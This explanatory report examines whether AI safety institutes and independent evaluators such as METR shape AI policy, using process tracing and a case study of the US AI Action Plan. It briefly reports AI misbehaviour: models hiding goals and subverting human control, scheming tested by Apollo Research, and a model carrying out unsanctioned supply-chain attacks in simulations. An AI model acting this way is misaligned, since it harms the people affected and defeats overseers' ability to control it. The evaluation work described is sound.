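# Do AI safety institutes and independent evaluators influence policy?

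## What are AI safety institutes and independent evaluators, and what may they do?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and advises on the harm they could do. The first two, in the United Kingdom and the United States, date from November 2023. They mostly study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Only a few companies build these, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Independent evaluators do much the same testing from outside both government and the industry. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit.

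AI safety institutes and independent evaluators test AI models so that officials don't have to rely on the word of developers, who know the most about a new model but are also about to sell it. For example, they can test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a hospital's network. In most countries, they need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model, and no official or company has to act on what they find.

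### Origins, names and place in government

Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, launched the AI Safety Institute there, building on a taskforce his government had started earlier that year. The United States announced an institute of the same name that week. *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* (MeriTalk, 2025) traces the American institute to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

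Both have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. In February 2025 the British body became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, its parent department at the time, called the change a "reset" and tied the institute's work to national security and to the government's plans for growth through AI (DSIT, 2025). Ministers wanted it to concentrate on threats such as cyber-attacks and weapons, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

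In June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* (2025), the centre kept more or less the same primary role of testing models, looking for vulnerabilities and dealing with AI companies.

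On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order kept the government's existing definition of AI, as Space.com noted in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026), so the new name does not change what the centre tests. Most of the centre's record dates from its time as CAISI, which is still the more convenient name.

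The two bodies sit in rather different parts of government. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency inside the Commerce Department, at some distance from the president. It may be moving closer. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* added that the White House had asked officials at the centre, which has no permanent director, to report informally to a White House office.

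UK AISI moved closer to the centre of power in a more orderly way. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up its parent department, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The institute already had a personal link to Downing Street, because Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both posts at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

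### One evaluation, from the agreement to the written result

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training the model to refuse or using a second program to scan its answers and block dangerous ones. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation done before a model's public release, usually by agreement with the developer.

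At CAISI the process starts with that agreement, which companies sign voluntarily. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. They cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research, and allow some of the work to take place in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

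Next the developer gives the testers access to the model, often in a version that the public will never use. According to NIST, developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. If the ordinary version refuses to explain how to attack a water plant, the tester learns very little about whether the model is capable of doing so. Without the refusal, the tester can estimate what someone could get from the model by stealing it or by bypassing its safeguards. In a separate test, evaluators measure how hard the safeguards are to bypass by trying to defeat them in the protected version.

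This kind of access requires secrecy, because an unreleased model is a commercial secret and its release date may be too. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which company's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

Evaluators test a model by setting it tasks and scoring what it does. A cyber evaluation might ask the model to find and exploit a weakness in a simulated network, and a biological one might ask it questions that a person would face when working in a laboratory. UK AISI publishes much of its testing software, including a toolkit called Inspect, so that other researchers can run and build on the same tests. Scoring is harder now that many models work as agents, carrying out long chains of steps without a person prompting each one.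 Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking exists would pass the agent even if it had made a serious mistake along the way.

Finally, the evaluators write up the results, which can go to the developer, government officials and the public. The developer may fix what the testers found. Specialists from across the US government can take part in CAISI's tests, and they give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. How much the public learns is the least predictable. UK AISI's findings often appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) found several vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI in the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and none credited to CAISI.

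CAISI published its own reports until June 2026, when administration officials told it to stop releasing model assessments, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (2026). CAISI has since issued general guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, as NIST's website shows. One of its last assessments before the halt, in April 2026, was of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Testing that model required no agreement because DeepSeek had released it for anyone to download. The procedure above applies only to models that a company keeps to itself.

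### Legal powers

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, groups the British, American and Japanese bodies together. All three are technical government institutions with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no regulatory powers. They do research, help to write standards and work with foreign counterparts. They cannot compel a company to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a problem. Transformer wrote that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the staff of CAISI, the American body.

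CAISI has a long mandate. According to MeriTalk, it includes testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, comparing American systems with those of adversaries, and looking for hidden backdoors in foreign models. It also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is an odd duty for a testing laboratory and hard to reconcile with a reputation for neutral measurement. The mandate has no basis in statute, so Lutnick was able to rename and redirect the centre on his own authority, and a successor could do the same. A bill before the House of Representatives would write CAISI into law.

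UK AISI is in much the same legal position, but its mandate focuses more on research. Besides testing models, it studies how to keep AI systems doing what their makers intend and how to oversee them if they do not. It also makes grants worth more than £15 million to outside researchers.

The European Union is the exception because its AI Office can, at least on paper, order companies to act on its findings, while UK AISI and CAISI have to persuade others to act on theirs. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives the European Commission powers over companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, and the Commission exercises them through the AI Office. It can demand documents and information. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model, with access that may extend to the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can then require the company to reduce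 a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Singapore, Canada and France have comparable bodies. Many of these institutes meet in a group now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. NIST reported that the group has published shared practices for testing. The network is a forum for discussing methods and has no authority over companies.

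### Money and staff

AP put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) gives the same amount for fiscal 2026 and each of the two years before. The AI Security Institute states its funding as £66 million per financial year, or about $89 million at the exchange rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026), which converts £120 million to $161 million. CAISI's allocation is therefore closer to one-ninth of the British budget, roughly in line with AP's estimate.

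Transformer puts the gap at "almost six times". Its figure differs because it counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, and so puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million.

Both budgets may grow. The House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, though FedScoop reported that its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told a hearing the real need was closer to $100 million. The British government promised UK AISI an additional £120 million in October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The annual increase depends on how long a period the Treasury spreads the money over.

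Staff numbers are less precise. UK AISI claims more than 100 technical staff, and Transformer estimates that the institute's total staff is more than three times the size of CAISI's, which would mean CAISI has dozens of people. Pay is one obstacle to hiring. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same House hearing that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

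### METR and other evaluators outside government

METR began as the evaluations project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit led by Paul Christiano, and later became a separate organisation. Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, reported in 2023 that Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, ran the project. Christiano went on to head AI safety at CAISI, and overlaps like this are common in such a small field. METR now has more than two dozen technical staff and studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most capable AI agents. Policymakers know it mainly for its "time horizons", which measure how long a task a model can complete.

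Donations pay for most of this work. METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED, and METR also lists foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts. UK AISI funds it too, and the European AI Office pays it for technical help in assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems. METR is independent in that it sits outside government, but some of its money comes from public bodies whose decisions its findings might influence.

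METR is stricter about money from AI companies. It has taken no funding from AI developers and accepts no payment for its risk assessments. It has also tightened its policy on donations from their employees. *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* described an earlier rule under which METR was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies.

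METR does accept free tokens, the units in which companies meter and bill the use of their models, in an amount it calls "significant". Barnes listed this free access among the reasons why METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She was right to, because even an evaluator that refuses a company's money cannot do its work if the company withdraws access to the model.

RAND, a much older and larger nonprofit research institution, received money through the Audacious Project alongside METR. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes RAND's evaluations as mainly about misuse by people, and METR's as about what AI systems can do autonomously. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, tests for scheming, in which a model pursues aims that it hides from its developers. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*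 (2025) argues for an evaluation industry modelled on larger, established ones. That raises the question of who pays evaluators. In financial auditing, for example, the audited company pays the auditor, an arrangement METR has refused for its own risk assessments.

None of these organisations has a legal right to see a model. METR's early pre-deployment tests were informal pilots, and it said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it did not yet have formal arrangements with guaranteed access. METR has since worked more closely with AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily took part in its Frontier Risk Report, a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents that developers use inside their own firms. Companies can still limit what an outside evaluator sees, as AP pointed out, or skip the evaluation altogether.

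## What would count as influence on a policy outcome?

METR, UK AISI and CAISI can affect policy only by persuading the people who decide it. A policy outcome is a law, an executive order, a regulatory decision, a budget or an official programme. A company's decision to delay a release because of a test counts separately. Policy outcomes that came after an evaluation are easy to find, but it is much harder to show that the evaluation contributed to them.

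### How officials use research

The sociologist Carol Weiss worked on the same difficulty in the 1970s, when the US government was paying for a great deal of social science and people had begun to ask whether officials used any of it. Weiss thought that research supplied the missing facts for a pending decision only in extraordinary circumstances, although most people assumed then, as many do now, that officials normally used it this way. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) sets out the types of research use that she and later scholars distinguished, and three of them matter most for AI evaluations.

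Instrumental influence means that a finding changes a specific decision. The US census is about the clearest example. A formula converts each state's population into seats in Congress, so a different count can change how many seats a state gets. Very few decisions depend on a finding this directly.

Conceptual influence means that a finding changes how officians understand a problem, without settling a specific decision. For example, figures showing that fewer people are starting small businesses may convince a government that it has a problem, but leave open whether to cut taxes or make loans easier to get. Weiss called this "enlightenment" and thought it was perhaps the most common way research matters. The William T. Grant Foundation's *One more take on the conceptual use of research evidence* describes a long-running study of US federal policymakers that suggests the same. Weiss did not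 think the effect was always good, because the ideas that reach officials this way are often oversimplified or wrong.

In symbolic use, officials cite a finding to justify a decision they have already made on other grounds. Boswell (2014) divides this into "substantiating" and "legitimising" uses. A minister who quotes an independent study to support a policy she already wanted is substantiating it. A ministry that points to its research unit as proof of its competence is using the unit to legitimise itself, whatever the unit has found. In Power to Persuade's *Why 'real' policy impact is so difficult to evidence*, Boswell gives the example of immigration policy, where she concluded that policymakers in Britain, Germany and the European Commission valued much, and probably most, of the research they used for these two purposes. She allowed that more technical fields may differ, and AI testing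 is technical. But a government can still point to its AI safety institute as a sign that it takes the risks seriously, even if no minister reads the institute's reports.

In practice, the types overlap. Amara, Ouimet and Landry (2004) surveyed 833 government officials for *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research* and found that all three types played a significant role at the same time. The National Research Council doubts that officials can reliably tell which kind of use they have made of a piece of research, so a minister's statement that a report changed her mind is weaker evidence than it sounds. The council also partly defends symbolic use, because once one side argues from evidence, its opponents find that evidence harder to ignore.

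### The counterfactual test

A finding influenced a decision if the decision would have been different without it. The difference can be in timing or scope. If an evaluation brought an order forward by three months, or narrowed it from all frontier models to one, it influenced the decision even if the government would have issued some order anyway.

Instrumental influence is hard to identify even when a politician gives research as his reason. In July 2000 Rocky Anderson, the mayor of Salt Lake City, ended the city's part in D.A.R.E., a drug-education programme for schools. His spokesman said that numerous studies had shown the programme to be ineffective (Bryant, 2000, *Salt Lake D.A.R.E. program gets the ax*). Anderson complained that none of the people who defended it before the city council had cited peer-reviewed research showing that it worked. But according to a news report in the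 Media Awareness Project's *Anderson Calls DARE A Fraud*, he had been promoting his own youth programmes since his election campaign the year before. The studies may have persuaded him, or he may have already wanted to end D.A.R.E. and found them convenient.

To apply the test, suppose the studies had found that D.A.R.E. worked. Anderson would have struggled to call it "a fraud on the people of America", as he did that June, and he could have run his own programmes alongside it. So the research probably changed the decision, though we can't know what would have happened in 2000 if the studies had found otherwise.

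Some evaluators would drop the counterfactual approach altogether. *Clearing the fog* (2020), from the development research institute IIED, argues that calculating an intervention's net effect cannot capture everything that contributes to a policy change, and proposes checking instead whether a clearly defined process of change took place. This is sensible advice about method, because there is no control group of governments that never saw a given report. But a claim that officials acted because of a finding is still a claim about what they would have done without it, and evidence of the process supports that claim.

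### When a new model prompts both the test and the policy

With AI evaluations, the main confounder is the model itself. Suppose a company builds a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. Evaluators test it because it is powerful. Officials hear about it from the company, newspapers and their own security agencies, and start drafting restrictions. The evaluators publish their results, and the government acts two weeks later. Anyone looking at the dates would think the evaluation led to the restrictions, but officials might have written the same ones even if nobody outside the company had tested the model.

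This problem gets worse as models become more capable, because the models that are tested most also alarm governments most. A correlation between evaluations and policy across many models would therefore be weak evidence that evaluations influence policy.

Causation can also run backwards. Officials already planning an order may ask for an evaluation to support it, and the evaluation will then appear just before the order.

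The best way to separate these explanations is to look for a detail in the decision that the model's existence alone doesn't explain. If the evaluators found the model dangerous only when connected to a particular kind of tool, and the order restricts only that kind of connection, the evaluation explains the order better than general alarm does. But the developer may have found and reported the same thing, in which case the officials did not need the evaluators.

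### Process tracing and its four tests

Political scientists investigate this kind of question with a method called process tracing. The researcher examines evidence from within a single case, usually a sequence of events, to see which explanation it supports (Collier 2011, *Understanding Process Tracing*). Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, puts the question as "Was X a cause of Y in case Z?"

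A claim of influence has to be narrow enough that evidence could show it to be false. *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating* (Befani, 2020) warns against testing statements as broad as "organisation X has influenced the policy of institution Y". It is better to claim that officials used a particular report to write a particular document, which then shaped a particular section of the policy.

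Collier describes four tests of a hypothesis, which differ in how much a researcher learns when it passes or fails. In the earlier example, a government restricts a model after an evaluator reports on its hacking ability.

A straw in the wind is weak evidence for or against influence, and it can't settle the question. For example, influence is slightly more likely if officials met the evaluators several times in the month before the order, and slightly less likely if they didn't meet at all that month.

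A hoop test checks a condition that must hold if the claim is true. Here, the evaluators' findings must have reached the officials before they settled the terms of the order. If the officials settled the terms on Monday and first heard of the findings on Wednesday, the claim is false. Passing the test doesn't confirm the claim, since officials receive plenty of reports that change nothing. Mahoney adds that passing counts for more when the test is harder to pass. If evaluators' findings rarely reach this group of officials, the fact that these did is some evidence for the claim.

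A smoking gun, such as a memo from the time recording that officials rewrote the order because of the evaluation, confirms the claim. Failing to find one weakens the claim only somewhat, because governments often change their minds without writing down why. Mahoney makes an exception for evidence that is normally easy to find. If this government routinely publishes such memos, a missing one weakens the claim more.

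A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others if the claim passes, and eliminates the claim if it fails. Complete minutes of the drafting might provide one. If they show that officials had agreed on a mild order, received the evaluation and nothing else, and then switched to a strict order, there is little doubt that the evaluation caused the change. Minutes showing that the evaluation changed nothing would rule out the claim that it had influence. BetterEvaluation, a website for people who assess programmes, notes that such evidence is rarely available.

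### A worked example

The four tests are points on a scale, and Bayes' theorem shows how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose that, before looking at the text of an order, an analyst thinks there is a 0.3 probability that an evaluation changed it. She then reads the order and finds that it cites the evaluation. She reckons that officials would include such a citation with probability 0.8 if the evaluation had mattered. But governments like to show that they have consulted experts, so she puts the probability of a citation at 0.4 even if it hadn't. The updated probability is

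$$P(\text{mattered}\mid\text{cited})=\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.4}=\frac{0.24}{0.52}\approx0.46$$

The citation raises her confidence that the evaluation had an effect from 30% to about 46%, so it is still slightly more likely than not that the evaluation changed nothing.

The result depends heavily on the 0.4, which measures how readily officials cite evaluations that made no difference. If they cite these as often as evaluations that did, this figure is also 0.8, the citation is not evidence of influence, and her estimate stays at 30%. If they almost never cite reports for show and the figure is 0.1, her estimate rises to 77%. Two people who disagree about whether an evaluation mattered may well agree about every document in the case and differ only on this number.

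The starting figure of 0.3 also matters. A figure below one half is reasonable because the National Research Council shares the view that officials more often use science to justify an opinion than to form a new one. It also cites an estimate that evidence-based programmes made up less than 0.2% of US nonmilitary discretionary spending in fiscal 2011. Experiments on officials and data on how often they accept advice would give a firmer starting figure. The figure should be higher for advisers officials find credible, relevant and fair.

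Befani works through a similar problem, in which one organisation's report may have influenced another's strategy, and estimates how likely each kind of evidence would be if the report did have influence and if it did not. The last two columns show the results of applying Bayes' theorem to those estimates, starting from even odds of influence.

| Evidence | Test | Probability if influence occurred | Probability if it did not | Confidence if found | Confidence if absent |
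|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report and strategy broadly agree | Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 66% | 9% |
| Large amounts of identical text | Smoking gun | 0.50 | 0.05 | 91% | 34% |
| Confidential drafts shared in advance | Straw in the wind | 0.70 | 0.15 | 82% | 26% |

Broad agreement between an evaluator's report and a policy is poor evidence of influence, although advocates often offer it. Shared drafts are fairly good evidence even though they are classed as a "straw in the wind", the label for a weak test, so the names of the tests are only a rough guide. Identical text is the strongest evidence of the three, but it shows only that officials used the report, not that they would otherwise have decided differently. They may have borrowed its language to defend a policy they had already chosen.

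The percentages are only rough. Fairfield and Charman, in *Formal Bayesian process tracing*, warn that putting numbers on qualitative evidence involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". They still think doing so can show exactly where scholars disagree, which is the best reason to do it here.

### Biases in the record

Confidential advice leaves no public trace. CAISI, for example, no longer publishes its model assessments. In the invented example, if the order had not cited the evaluation, the analyst's confidence would have fallen from 30% to 12.5%. But suppose the evaluation was confidential, and officials had only a 10% chance of citing it if it had mattered and a 5% chance if it had not. A missing citation would then lower her confidence only to 29%. She would learn almost nothing from it, and it would give her no reason to believe in hidden influence.

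The opposite bias arises because evaluators and their funders have reasons to claim credit. Nonprofits have to show donors that their money achieved something, and government institutes have to defend their budgets. British universities have a similar incentive because the REF, the national assessment of their research, rewards influence outside academia. Boswell suspects that much of the "impact" they claim in the REF is really symbolic use.

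Testimony from inside government doesn't remove the problem. Befani gives the example of an official who is on good terms with an organisation and says that its work influenced his institution. A biased analyst treats this as a smoking gun without asking what else might have led the official to say so. People in AI safety move between evaluators and government, so many of the witnesses who know most about a decision will have such ties. Befani also warns against investigating one favoured organisation's contacts with officials while ignoring everyone else's. An analyst who wants to know whether METR influenced a decision should look just as hard for the influence of RAND, the developer and the intelligence agencies.

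Preventing a bad policy is also influence, but even an unbiased search will tend to miss it. If officials plan to ban a model, then drop the plan because an evaluation shows that the model is no more dangerous than products already on sale, the evaluation has changed their decision. But there is no order that could cite the evaluation, and the officials may prefer not to mention that they considered a ban.

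Researchers can still study things that didn't happen, if there were definite occasions when they might have. Collier discusses work by Nina Tannenwald, who argued that horror at the use of nuclear weapons in 1945 created a taboo that helped keep the United States from using them in later crises. Tannenwald drew on official documents, memoirs and biographies, and weighed the taboo against rival explanations. For an AI policy, the equivalent evidence would be an abandoned draft, a withdrawn bill, or the recollections of someone involved in the discussions. This evidence could also leave the cause in doubt, since a proposed ban might have been dropped because of its cost, a lobbying campaign or a change of minister.

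## How do test findings reach policymakers, and where do they stop?

Evaluators can reach officials through confidential briefings, published reports, developers' system cards, testimony and consultation responses, technical standards, staff who move into government, and international assessments. Most of the fastest routes are private, so they are hard to check, and most of the public ones are slow.

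### Confidential briefings

A briefing is the fastest route because evaluators can warn officials before a company releases a model. In the United States the warning would normally start at CAISI, whose duties include serving as the industry's main government contact for AI testing (House Science Committee, 2026). CAISI can then pass the warning to the White House or to the agencies whose specialists take part in its tests.

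Secrecy limits whom evaluators can tell about their findings. An independent evaluator that has promised a developer confidentiality may need the company's permission to speak to officials. Inside government, the obstacle is security clearance. In its *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a comment on the White House's plans for AI, METR warned that tests of models' knowledge of weapons would overlap heavily with classified information. It wanted NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to get help from government specialists in chemical and nuclear hazards. It also wanted testing to be quick, since slow tests delay harmless products and leave dangerous capabilities unsecured for longer.

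A warning can also reach an agency that has no power to act on it. The law firm Steptoe suggested in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* that CAISI's evaluations could lead to regulations, but another agency would have to decide that the problem was its responsibility and write them. If the developer never shares the model, evaluators have no findings to report.

### Published reports and system cards

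Anyone can read a published report, including legislators and governments that have no testing institute. Reports can also appear fairly quickly: UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) gave the headline results of tests from April 2024 in time for the AI summit in Seoul the following month. But those tests covered models already on sale, and reports on new models often come out after the release too. On 28 September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other organisations install) in simulations. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra on 3 September, so the published report was too late to affect that decision, though officials could still use it to decide whether government departments should run the model.

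In June 2026 the US administration ordered CAISI to stop releasing model assessments, which has narrowed this route. The reports that CAISI did publish had no visible effect on other agencies. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists its evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment with UK AISI of the hacking ability of a third, Kimi K3. The think tank found nothing in the public record showing how agencies use the findings when they buy software or protect infrastructure. It suggested that the AI industry's own confusion about what benchmarks mean could explain the gap. A procurement officer can hardly act on a score if specialists disagree about what it implies.

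Developers usually publish system cards with the model, so the cards come out sooner than many independent reports. Their main readers are customers, researchers and journalists, and no official has to read them. The company selling the model also decides what goes in, even when the card describes an outside evaluator's work. METR, for example, cited OpenAI's system card to support its statement to the White House that it had tested GPT-4.5.

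### Testimony and consultation responses

Witnesses at a hearing can explain a technical result and answer questions about it, but legislators choose the witnesses and the date. The House hearing on the AI Action Plan took place in January 2026, six months after the plan and too late to shape it. Legislators who are persuaded must still pass a law or put pressure on ministers. British parliamentarians have made some use of UK AISI's work in this way.

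A response to a consultation goes directly to the officials writing a policy, usually while they can still change it, and can include unpublished results. For example, a comment from METR summarised its forthcoming research on time horizons, which found that the length of tasks AI systems could handle had grown more than a hundredfold in five years. But everyone else can respond too. METR's comment was one of 10,068, and officials did not have to answer any of them.

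### Technical standards

Standards turn testing methods into written guidance that companies, agencies and foreign governments can follow. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) gives the example of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, on which Japan modelled its own AI guidelines. The framework influenced policy abroad, but the American institute's test findings played no part in this, because NIST published the framework in January 2023, before the institute existed.

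Standards take a long time to write, and most of NIST's are voluntary. They also tend to cover how to measure a risk and leave others to decide what to do about a bad result. Technical standards are also subject to politics. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework.

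### Staff who move into government

Some findings reach government because it hires people who already know them, such as Paul Christiano at CAISI and Jade Leung, who came to UK AISI from OpenAI. Such hires can explain an evaluation to a minister on the day it arrives, and they know which results to distrust.

The European AI Office still had no head of its AI safety unit and no chief scientist more than 104 days after its launch in 2024, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. The American institute had hired Christiano within 74 days. While such posts are empty, an office may have nobody responsible for understanding the findings it receives.

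Staff can leave, and a new government may not trust those who stay. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) argued that safety institutes could build credibility and use it later, when risks became more concrete and politicians were ready to act. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed and redirected the American institute. Leicht also described how experts can damage their own credibility. Advocates had left some decision-makers with an exaggerated sense of how soon AI would help people make pathogens, and lost credibility when later evidence suggested the risk was still limited.

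### METR's comment and the AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan is a good case for tracing influence because both the advice and the policy are public. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a plan within 180 days, and on 6 February the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments. METR submitted its comments on 15 March, the deadline. The White House published the plan on 23 July.

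METR gave three reasons for concern. AI systems were carrying out longer tasks on their own, they were getting better at AI research itself, and they might develop unintended goals and hide them. It then made four requests:

1. The government should work with AI companies to improve their information security and internal controls.
2. NIST should lead the writing of formal standards for how and when developers measure dangerous capabilities. METR wanted these to cover weapons and hacking, and also long autonomous work, automated AI research and the ability to subvert human control.
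3. The government should prepare rules that it might need later, including compulsory reporting, outside oversight and stronger security for AI systems above certain thresholds.
4. It should measure how far AI was automating research and development, and how much AI developers and other critical industries relied on it.

Other respondents made some of the same requests. *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy* (Covarrubias, 2025) summarised Anthropic's requests, made nine days before METR's, for more government capacity to test models, security standards for AI laboratories, and better official understanding of AI's economic effects. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025) went further than METR's third request. *AI in every home*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reviewed 755 comments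 from organisations and found wide support for NIST's framework and for some kind of guardrail on high-risk uses.

| METR's request | What matches in the plan | What is missing | Who else asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security at AI companies | Defense, Homeland Security, CAISI and intelligence agencies are to help developers protect AI from hackers and insiders | Graduated security levels; internal controls at the companies | Anthropic |
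| Standards for measuring capabilities | CAISI is to test frontier models for weapons and cyber risks, with help from expert agencies | Formal standards for developers; tests of autonomy, AI research and control subversion | Anthropic, on testing; many organisations, on a role for NIST |
| Reporting, oversight and security rules above thresholds | Nothing | All three | Center for AI Policy, on audits; many organisations, on guardrails |
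| Measuring the automation of research | Statistical agencies are to study AI and jobs, using a Census Bureau survey that METR had also named | Any measure of automated research | Anthropic, on economic effects |

White House policy came closest to METR's first request. The White House listed "insider threats" among the dangers, as METR had. It also ordered new technical standards for high-security data centres, and METR had suggested that government and industry develop secure data centres together. But the White House wanted the standards for military and intelligence work, while METR was mainly worried about the theft of models from the companies that make them.

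The White House adopted roughly half of what METR wanted on testing. It told CAISI to evaluate frontier models for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks, in partnership with developers, and to draw on other agencies' expertise. METR had asked for much the same help from other agencies. CAISI's June mandate already included most of these duties, and specialists from other agencies had been joining its tests since late 2024, so the White House could have written this part of the plan by describing CAISI's existing duties.

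The fourth request names a survey that METR had also singled out, but this may not reflect METR's influence. METR had recommended adding more questions about AI to the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to firms every two weeks. The White House told the agencies to study the labour market with data they already collected, and this survey was the obvious source of data on how many firms use AI. An official at the Census Bureau could have suggested it without having heard of METR.

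The third request had little chance. On his first day in office, Trump had revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies to report their largest training runs. METR proposed the new rules only if circumstances later warranted them, but the White House left them out, along with the guardrails that many other respondents wanted.

These matches are weak evidence that METR influenced the plan. The Digital Government Hub's *AI Action Plan Database* (2025) describes a collection of over 4,700 recommendations from the comments, and the plan contains 103. With so many suggestions, almost anything the White House did would match somebody's request. Industry, security agencies and the administration also had reasons to want American AI companies protected from foreign spies.

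This evidence is weak, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the White House had a 90% chance of including help with security in the plan if METR's comment had influenced it, and an 80% chance if nobody there had read the comment. Someone who was 30% confident that the comment had influenced the White House should then become only about 33% confident after finding the recommendation in the plan.

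We can infer even less from the lack of a citation. METR's comment ends with standard wording that lets the government reuse its contents without attribution. The plan's 30 footnotes cite only American laws, official documents and a speech by the Vice President, so they don't show whether the White House listened to any outside adviser.

A better test of METR's influence is whether the plan adopted requests that few others would have made. METR's most distinctive requests concerned automated AI research, long autonomous tasks and models that subvert human control, but the plan did not call for the government to measure any of these. The nearest match is a research programme on "AI control systems", on making models harder to manipulate, and on understanding how they work inside. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency was to lead it with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. In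 AI safety research, "control" means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. Someone familiar with that research probably contributed to the passage, but that person could have come from any of the three agencies, an AI company or another nonprofit. This is some evidence that the wider research field influenced the plan's concepts, but very little evidence that METR did.

IAPP notes that the plan has no legal force, so even a perfect match would not have bound anyone. The Wilson Center found that, as of 27 August 2026, seven of the 103 recommendations had a completed public output, 54 were partly implemented and nine were in progress. It could not verify the other 33. Work on data-centre security, for example, had reached an initial NIST draft.

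### The International AI Safety Report

Governments can also learn about evaluations from the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on advanced AI chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report grew out of the Bletchley summit, and UK AISI published the first version, which involved 30 countries, in May 2024. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Its readers are ministers and officials, many of them in countries that cannot test frontier models themselves.

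The report collects published research, including evaluators' results, and assesses how strong the evidence is. It does not include model tests of its own. The 2026 edition, for example, used METR's measurements to describe how quickly AI agents were taking on longer programming tasks. This gives an evaluator's finding a wider audience and the backing of other scientists. But because the report relies on published research, it leaves out confidential results, and the results it includes may be months old, a long time in AI, when a minister reads them.

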